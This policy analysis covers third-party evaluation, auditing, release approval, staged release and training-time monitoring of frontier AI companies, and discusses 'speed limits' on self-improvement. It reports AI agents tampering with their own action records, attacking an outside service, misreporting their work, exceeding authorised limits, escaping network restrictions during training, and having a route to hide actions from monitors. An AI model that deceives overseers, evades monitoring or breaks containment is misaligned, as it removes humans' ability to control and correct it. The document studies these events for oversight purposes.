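- Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board and to publish their methods, findings and terms. Companies should have a limited time to make redactions, and only for reasons such as security, privacy and trade secrets.
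- Companies shouldn't punish evaluators for unflattering findings, for example by suing them. Evaluators' funding should also be safe in such cases.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff.

These conditions are good on payment, access and editing. They are weaker in that the company still chooses its evaluators and doesn't have to act on what they find.

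Anthropic's arrangement with METR seems to meet most of the conditions. Its choice of the consulting firm Accenture as another evaluator is harder to defend. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is much too big to depend on Anthropic, but in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to bring Claude to corporate customers and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on it. That looks like the sort of "significant commercial business" the Forum's first condition rules out.

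### Can employees speak freely?

Embedded evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

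The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that Korbak was told the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

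Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the rules said. A company has to be able to fire people who leak secrets, and if it couldn't, it would let evaluators see much less. But even if OpenAI was justified, an employee who reads that a colleague lost their job after talking to METR may decide to say nothing.

California's whistleblower protections for AI workers don't solve this, because they cover reports to officials and managers but not conversations with a private evaluator. Companies could fix much of the problem by writing down what staff may tell evaluators and promising not to punish honest mistakes. Such a promise would also benefit the companies, because an evaluator needs candid answers to give a convincing endorsement.

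### Do companies act on what reviewers find?

The best evidence is fairly discouraging. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center paper by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, covers 449 evaluations of frontier models by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations since March 2023. These contained 1,120 findings, of which 211 were bad news about a particular model or developer and might indicate a safety hazard.

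Casper and colleagues classed 179 of the 211 findings as significant risks, and for 154 of these (86%) they found no specific public response from the company. They counted a response only if it was a proportionate measure, such as a new safeguard, model change or access restriction, that the company publicly linked to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

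The 86% figure probably overstates how often companies do nothing. A company that fixed a problem quietly or without crediting the evaluator would count as not responding. Evaluators also often tell a company about a flaw before they publish, so the company may have already dealt with it. Casper, who signed the Forum's letter and contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, isn't a neutral observer either. Still, companies that are fixing these problems could easily say so, and it would make them look good.

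The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes in the United States and makes recommendations. It can't force anyone to follow them, but the Department of Transportation has to reply within 90 days and say whether it will act. A similar rule requiring AI companies to respond to reviewers' recommendations would cost very little. It would reveal fixes that companies might otherwise make quietly, and make it much harder for executives to claim later that they hadn't known about a danger.

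### Making review binding

No reviewer in these examples could make a company change anything. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI does require developers who sign it to use outside evaluators for their most capable models. Developers are exempt if a model is similar to one that developers have already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The second exception is understandable, but it gives companies little reason to help increase the supply of evaluators.

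The United States has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI.) On 3 December, the White House said the six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026).

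A deadline is better than an open-ended pledge, but this one requires the companies to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. The companies also choose the auditors, and the Accord is voluntary, so a bad audit result wouldn't by itself oblige a company to do anything. Four weeks is enough time to sign a contract with an auditor, but not to do an AAL-2 audit.

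The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would use licensed verifiers to check developers. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier that approves bad work, which gives verifiers a reason to be careful. But if companies can still choose and pay their verifiers, they will be tempted to pick the most lenient one that has kept its licence. A good law would also have to specify what happens when a company fails a check.

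Anthropic drafted its own bill, which leaked in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes it as a version of the FRONTIER Act with some tougher provisions and some looser ones. The draft would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing.

SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and that certified developers get some protection from lawsuits over injuries. This would give companies a good reason to volunteer for review, but also a reason to look for a lenient certifier, and a mistaken certificate could weaken an injured person's case. AB 1405, introduced in California the same year, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. This would make bad auditors easier to identify, but it wouldn't require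 anyone to hire a good one.

Another option is a standards body run by the industry. American nuclear companies set one up in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors visit and rate every plant, and a bad rating can raise the plant's insurance costs. The companies take it seriously partly because an accident at one plant would hurt all of them. AI companies are in a similar position, since a catastrophe caused by one of them would probably bring strict rules for all. But the nuclear body keeps its reports confidential, and it is backed by a federal regulator that can shut a plant down. Without that backing, an AI standards body would depend on companies' willingness to criticise one another.

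Brundage and colleagues prefer an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, which gave the firm a strong reason not to upset its client. The AI version would be a nonprofit that inspects audits and can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve its standards. The nonprofit would not need to employ enough experts to audit every AI company itself.

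### Evaluator shopping

A company can get a good review by asking several evaluators and publishing only the result it likes. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each of five evaluators would independently have an 80% chance of finding it. If the company hires one, there is a 20% chance that it gets a clean report. If it secretly hires all five, the chance that at least one of them misses the flaw is:

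1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

The evaluators are equally competent and honest in both cases, but the company gets a misleading result more than three times as often when it chooses which report to publish.

The simplest remedy is a public register where companies would have to record every review before it begins. Standard contracts would also help by preventing companies from rewarding friendly evaluators with better access. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard for such terms, AEF-1, which some evaluators have started to use. Assigning auditors at random, as in Gujarat, would completely prevent companies from shopping for friendly ones, but this works only if there are enough good auditors.

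### Too few experts

There may not be enough qualified reviewers. If every company in the Future of Life Institute's index had a team of six, as Anthropic does, the nine companies would need 54 people who understand frontier models well. Six people are also very few for a company with thousands of employees and hundreds of millions of records. AI can help read the records, but the investigation at OpenAI showed the risk of relying on a model that might share the faults under investigation.

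The people who know the technology best have often worked at the companies and may still own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with direct holdings in a company from leading an audit of it. Recent employees could still help with a narrow technical task, as long as the audit report disclosed their connection. This seems a reasonable compromise, since a completely independent auditor who doesn't understand the technology would be easy to fool.

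The small number of companies also makes it hard for auditors to be financially independent. Accounting rules often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An AI auditor paid equally by nine companies would get 11% of its fees from each, and one paid equally by only the three leading companies would get 33% from each. Philanthropists could pay instead, or an industry-wide levy could supply a common fund. METR already avoids taking fees for these assessments, but it still needs the companies' cooperation.

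### Capture

Evaluators can come to see things the company's way even if nobody pays them to. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that accountants would generally have to step aside from auditing people they had dated or lived with.

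METR's record is some evidence that friendship doesn't sway its reviews of Anthropic. It told Anthropic in May that its evidence didn't support its conclusion, and it publicly criticised the August report quite harshly. An organisation that wanted only to please Anthropic wouldn't have done either. But METR agreed with the August report's main conclusion about misalignment, and readers who don't have access to all the evidence can't rule out that friendship influenced that judgment.

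SE Gyges is right about authority. In his comparison with bank supervisors, Amodei leaves out that the supervisors work for the government and that a bank can't make them leave. Even that authority isn't complete protection. In a 2009 review for the New York Federal Reserve, Columbia finance professor David Beim found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they watched.

Rotating evaluators between companies would make close friendships less likely, as would a waiting period before an evaluator can take a job at a company they have reviewed. Reviewing several companies together also helps. In early 2026, METR studied the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the four had the right to approve the industry-wide report, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. However, METR said it hadn't designed this pilot to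 hold companies robustly to account.

These measures would do little good if a company could end the arrangement after a bad report. Until a law prevents that, companies could at least promise to give several months' notice before removing an evaluator, and let the evaluator publish its own account of why it had to leave.

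## What checks before release and during training can do

A pre-deployment check can stop a release, because the company doesn't go ahead until the model passes. An outside reviewer can warn the public about a model but usually can't stop the company from releasing it. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, after it failed safety tests. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, the new model was more deceptive than the old one, sometimes gave a false account of its work, and did not reliably stay within what users had authorised.

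### Tests, safety cases and approvals

A test produces a measurement, such as how often a model ignores its instructions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. An approval is a decision to go ahead, made by someone who could have refused. OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra against its own standard and then decided not to approve the model.

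Safety cases come from older industries. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people, Britain began requiring offshore operators to submit them to a regulator. For AI, a safety case might start with the claim that releasing a model won't cause a major cyberattack. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described the main ways to support such a claim. The developer can argue that the model isn't capable enough, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try even if it could. Each argument needs different evidence, and the first stops holding as models become more capable.

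Writing the argument down makes it easier to find the weak step. Suppose a model attempts something dangerous in one task in 1,000, and monitoring misses one attempt in 100. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous attempt goes undetected once in 100,000 tasks. But they may not be independent, since in July OpenAI's agents tampered with records of their own actions. If the worst attempts are also the hardest to notice, the true rate could be close to one in 1,000.

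The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the plane's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. An AI company would do well to pay a second team to argue that the model is unsafe.

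### What 10,000 clean tests prove

Suppose testers run a model 10,000 times and see no failures. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^10,000. The highest rate that still gives the result a 5% chance is:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/10,000

If testers run 10,000 trials and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the model fails no more than about three times in 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because for any large number n of trials without a failure, the upper limit is about 3/n. If people use the model 100 million times a day, it could still fail up to 30,000 times a day.

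The true rate could be much lower, or even zero. But to show with the same confidence that the model fails no more than once a day, the testers would need 300 million clean trials. At one cent each, these would cost $3 million, which a frontier developer can easily afford. If each trial were a long agent task costing $10, the total would be $3 billion. Repeated testing is therefore a poor way to rule out rare disasters by agents, though it works decently for common faults in short answers.

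The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, but testers often write a few scenarios and vary the wording. If 10,000 trials come from 100 scenarios and the wording makes no difference, the testers have only 100 independent trials. The limit is then 3%, or three million failures a day. Criminals cause a similar problem after release. Once one of them finds a prompt that gets past the safeguards, thousands of others can copy it.

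The other weak assumption is that the tests are realistic. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, suspects that the tests companies publish haven't reflected how people use the models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

OpenAI has tried to make its tests more realistic by building them from past conversations. AI Brief (2026) reports that the company used about 1.3 million conversations, with identifying details removed, to predict how often new models would misbehave after release. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so if OpenAI predicted ten failures per million uses, there was about an even chance that the real number would be between seven and 15. Models were also less likely to recognise that these were tests.

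This is an improvement for faults that happen fairly often. But a fault that never appears in 1.3 million conversations could still occur more than 200 times a day in a model used 100 million times a day. Old conversations also contain few examples of things that only a new model can do.

### Who should be able to stop a release?

Tests cannot settle how much risk is acceptable, so somebody has to decide. In June 2026, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the final decision be taken away from the companies. He wants rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a computing-power threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk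 was unacceptable. The testers could work for a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework at the same time. An agency could act on any of four grounds:

- The company hasn't completed or published the required reports.
- Its outside evaluator isn't qualified or independent enough.
- The evaluator didn't have enough time or access.
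- The company's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found that its models pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards.

The agency could then fine the company, stop it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. The third ground, giving the required evaluator too little time, is particularly useful. When the UK AI Security Institute ran short of time with GPT-6 Astra, it could only tell OpenAI so. Under a rule like this, the lack of time would itself be a violation.

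However, the framework is weaker than the comparison with aircraft suggests, because it doesn't require approval before release. Evaluators would "regularly" review a company's latest risk report, which might be six months old, and the agency would judge the models "as deployed". This is closer to recalling faulty cars. It may still be the best a new agency could manage, but a recall doesn't help much once a model has caused an irreversible disaster.

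OpenAI had proposed its own plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that OpenAI's evaluator couldn't block a release, and that nobody has yet built most of what the plan needs, including clear thresholds and organisations to do the assessments. Amodei's plan depends on many of the same missing pieces.

A regulator would also make mistakes. Suppose it reviews 40 models a year, one of which is dangerous, and its tests catch 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. On average, it would flag 0.9 dangerous models and 3.9 safe ones a year, so more than four in five flagged models would be safe. The tests would still be worth running, because missing the dangerous model could be far worse than delaying four safe ones. But a bad result should lead to a longer investigation rather than straight to a ban.

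The United States already has a loose form of approval. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* describes a voluntary federal review whose details the government hadn't published. Without published criteria, companies can't prepare for a review, and the public can't tell whether officials are stopping dangerous models or helping their friends. Anthropic's framework offers some protection against this because the agency would have to treat equally capable models alike and companies could challenge it in court. In one version, the agency could impose penalties only by suing.

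### Liability and staged release

A government can let companies release models without approval and make them pay for any harm the models cause. Liability doesn't require an official to predict which model will be dangerous, and it gives the people who know the model best a reason to be careful. It works well for frequent, limited harms, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files, but badly for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth.

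A country can have both product liability and an approval process. David Sacks opposes replacing liability with approval, but Anthropic's framework wouldn't do that. Under it, a company that followed the federal rules would get neither immunity from state lawsuits nor a presumption in its favour. That seems right, because a regulator that examines four risks for a few weeks can't vouch for everything else a model might do.

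In a staged release, a company starts with a few users and adds more if nothing goes wrong. Suppose 1,000 partners each use a model 1,000 times without a serious failure. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate is then three in a million, or 300 failures a day at full scale. That limit is 100 times lower than the one from 10,000 clean tests, and it is based on real use.

The partners are unusually trustworthy, though, so their experience is a poor guide to what criminals will do. The stages also have to last long enough for people to fix the problems they find. OpenAI planned a few days between Astra's limited release and its wider one, which was enough time to notice an outage but not to fix security flaws across the internet. Staging doesn't work at all if the company publishes the model's weights.

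### Why a release check can come too late

Approval, liability and staged release mostly concern products. Even a perfect release check wouldn't have prevented the break-ins of summer 2026, which happened during training and testing.

Internal use creates a similar gap. Chan told reporters that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing", and that the companies hadn't always switched on internal safeguards. One company told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey that outsiders may finish their tests only after broad internal use.

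The third problem is that someone who steals a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests and run it without the software that blocks dangerous answers. Any safety case that relied on those safeguards no longer holds. So a company needs strong security from the moment a training run produces a dangerous model, which may be months before the planned release.

Stricter release rules could increase the risk from internal use. If approval takes six months and internal use needs no approval, a company will spend that time working with a model that outsiders know little about. This is a good reason to start the checks earlier, not to weaken the release rules.

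### Checks during training

The easiest early check is to have a company tell the government, before it starts a very large training run, how much computing power it will use and when it expects to finish. This takes almost no extra work, since the company has to plan the run anyway. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required reports of this kind. The EU still requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations. If outside estimates of Astra's training dates are right, notice in January would have given evaluators seven months to prepare before OpenAI finished the model in August.

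A company could try to hide a run by using fewer chips, but the run would take much longer. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 chips complete 10^26 operations in a little over three weeks, while 10,000 chips take almost eight months. But notice reveals only the size of a run, not what the model will be able to do.

Testers can learn more by testing the copies of a model that engineers save during training. If they tested a copy each time the total computing power used doubled, a run that went from 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 operations would need five or six rounds of tests. Training can continue during the tests, but the results will then describe an older version of the model. Partly trained models are also harder to test, because testers may need to train a copy further to see what it can do. A low score at this stage may only mean that nobody has drawn out the ability yet.

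Developers can also try a new training method on a small scale before using it on their largest model. This catches mistakes using little compute, but some behaviour may appear only in the larger model.

Monitoring tracks what the model does during training. Managers mainly have to decide which activity to cover, who gets the alerts, and what those people must do. False alarms make all of this harder. Suppose a company has a million agent runs a week, ten of which are serious. Its monitors detect nine of the ten and wrongly flag one harmless run in 1,000. Staff will get about 1,000 false alarms and nine real ones. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take about 13 people working full time, and staff who have just seen a hundred false alarms in a row will need discipline to treat the next one as real.

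A stopping rule helps with this. The company decides in advance what will stop a run, who can stop it, and what has to be true before it restarts, so staff don't have to argue about what counts as serious while the run is going badly. The restart conditions are easy to neglect, as OpenAI's restart on 7 July showed.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI tried nearly all of these checks over the following three months:

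| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI held back |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Two weeks of RL on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | It announced that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level in hacking | Internal work on Astra without stronger security |
| 18 August | It announced new monitoring and security rules | Its largest planned RL run, and other work that didn't yet meet the rules |
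| 3 September | It began releasing Astra | |
| 20 September | An agent in training got round its network restrictions | Training of its most capable models |
| 28 September | News broke that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed its safety tests | The October release |
| 1 October | It resumed training | |

As part of its August measures, OpenAI did smaller runs while the largest run was on hold, to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. It moved safety research onto the more secure systems first, so that a pause in other work wouldn't delay the research meant to end that pause. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including training and tests.

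The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something worrying. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a critical breach. Even if everything worked, an agent could have about an hour before anyone stopped it.

The new rule matters because it makes uncertainty a reason to pause, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to a hacking test and advised that the test could go on. The rule might not have stopped that test, since staff may not have recognised the alert as a critical breach, but it would have made continuing harder to justify.

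OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. If a company spends $1 billion a year running models in training and tests, monitoring them would add about $200 million. By Learned Hand's formula, monitoring is worth the cost if it reduces the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by more than one in 50,000. A company would have to be very confident in its models to decide that monitoring wasn't worth the money.

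The new system got its first known serious test on 20 September. An agent was training on a search task without permission to use the internet. It found that a service for looking up web addresses could carry messages outside, and used it to question a public chatbot (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

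Two and a half hours is five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI's rule gives staff to clear a critical alert. It is also about a hundredth of the time it took in July, when agents misbehaved for 11 days before OpenAI began to stop them. Monitoring had clearly improved, but containment and shutdown still weren't good enough. A shutdown system needs regular drills, like fire drills.

OpenAI then required more before restarting than it had on 7 July. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of the new environment, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that a separate review by METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production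 safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this.

OpenAI released Astra, one of the models it had held back, less than a month after first saying it might be Critical. The Beijing news site Qianlong (2026) reported that OpenAI had decided never to restart the run that escaped in September, and to begin a new one with more training against such behaviour. In October, OpenAI announced that it had resumed training its most advanced models in general, but BNN Bloomberg's account doesn't mention the large run that was on hold in August. Unless outsiders know what evidence finally leads OpenAI to resume that run, they can't tell whether the hold was a real stopping rule or just a delay.

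Companies can also reach different decisions from similar evidence. Days before OpenAI announced its August measures, Anthropic said it would not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, praised OpenAI's pause and argued that companies should take "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard. In principle this is better than a fixed delay, because a dangerous model needs more time than a safe one. But a company under pressure to launch will be tempted to decide that it has already taken enough time.

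### Limits on pace

A law could instead set a minimum time. In November 2026, Amodei published an outline for legislation with five elements, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
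2. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. The government could block internal training and use as well as commercial releases.
3. Every frontier company would have embedded evaluators.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent recursive self-improvement without human involvement.
5. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second element fills the biggest gap in Amodei's June proposal, which dealt mainly with release. The fourth is the most original. When a company finished a model much more capable than the last, nobody would be allowed to use it to help build future frontier models for a period that Amodei suggests should be perhaps 60 to 90 days.

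This would slow a company down less than it sounds, because its researchers could carry on with the previous model. Suppose the new model would let them work s times as fast. A wait of w days then sets them back by:

w × (1 − 1/s)

If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 75-day wait delays the company's research by 25 days. If it makes research ten times as fast, the delay is 67.5 days. The limit therefore has little effect on ordinary progress and a much larger one in the situation Amodei fears, where each model greatly speeds up work on the next. The company could also keep selling the new model during the wait, so waiting should cost it much less money than delaying a release for the same period.

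Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. The company may lengthen it over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Anthropic has also moved more than 100 staff to safety work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called the six-week delay to the company's next model "very substantial".

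Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that recursive self-improvement might need only six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because work with older models would continue.

A two-week wait barely slows anything down, but it also gives testers little time, since METR needs one to two weeks for a single time-horizon evaluation. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be enough for a basic outside audit and some repairs. Amodei presents the 14 days as an experiment and a "first small step", which is fair as long as further steps follow.

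Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, suggests a different rule, under which the company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, but everyone else could. Howard argues that the frontier then wouldn't advance and no company would get too far ahead. But a close rival could use the best model to overtake its maker, and the cycle would then repeat with their roles reversed. The rule would spread power more evenly without necessarily slowing anyone down. Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself, and offers the idea as a challenge to people who do.

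### Could anyone enforce a speed limit?

A law that imposes a waiting period would have to define "significantly greater capabilities", and companies could easily dispute the definition. A company could train five models in a row, each 1.2 times as capable as the last, and claim that none was a significant advance, even though the fifth would be about 2.5 times as capable as the model that preceded the series. To prevent this, the law would have to compare each new model with the last one that had completed a full wait.

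A rule against using a new model for research that improves future models would have unclear boundaries. An engineer might use the model to fix a bug in software that both the product team and the training team rely on, and safety research can also make models more capable. Evaluators inside the company could check records of who used the model and for what. They could easily miss small violations, but large ones would be hard to hide, and a rule that stopped 90% of such use would still slow self-improvement considerably.

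If customers can use the new model during the wait, a rival developer could buy access and use it for research. The company would have to restrict some customers as well as its own staff, which isn't easy when both use the model mainly to write code.

The fifth element, a limit on the whole industry's pace, is much harder to turn into a rule. Even METR's estimates of how fast time horizons double vary more than twofold, and a legal limit based on such an uncertain measure would lead to repeated lawsuits. Governments could limit computing power instead, though better training methods would gradually make that limit less effective.

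An international limit also needs inspections. Scientific American reports that Anthropic has pointed to agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for a global slowdown, and said that all the leading companies would have to take part. Under the 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors each watched the other country destroy its missiles, 2,692 in total. Inspectors could count AI chips too, but unlike missiles, the same chips can either train a dangerous model or answer customers' everyday questions. Even the missile treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of cheating.

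American politics may be the more immediate obstacle. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the strictest state bills on AI have failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do have become law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Requirements to give notice of large training runs and to assess risks before internal use have the best chance of becoming law, since they cost companies little and several already do something similar.

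### Which models should the rules cover?

Anthropic's framework would cover companies that develop models using more than 10^25 computing operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The financial condition would exempt most small companies, which addresses much of the complaint that the 10^25 threshold catches too many developers. It would also exempt a small company with a very dangerous model.

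The threshold will get worse as a measure of danger, because training a dangerous model will take less and less computing power. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which gives it some of the large model's abilities with much less computation. Anthropic acknowledges that the law may eventually need a threshold based on what models can do.

Safety requirements can't depend only on a model's abilities, because before training a company knows only how much computing power the run will use. It is therefore better to use computing power to trigger notice and early tests, then use the results of those tests to decide when to require expensive safeguards.

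OpenAI already uses a simple version of the second kind of trigger. Its monitoring rules apply to any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, however much computing power went into it. A regulator could name a reference model and apply the stricter rules to every model that matches it on agreed tests. Companies would have a reason to train models that scored just below the reference model, so the regulator would have to keep some of the tests secret.
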